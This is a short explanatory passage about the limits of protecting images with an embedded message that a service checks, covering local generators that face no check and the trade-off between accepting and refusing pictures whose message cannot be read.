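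This works only where a service checks for the message. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an editor who runs a generator on their own computer faces no such check. The service must also decide whether to accept pictures without a readable message. If it accepts them, a purified picture can pass as one that was never protected. If it refuses them, it also turns away ordinary photographs, including protected ones whose message was damaged by a website's routine compression.
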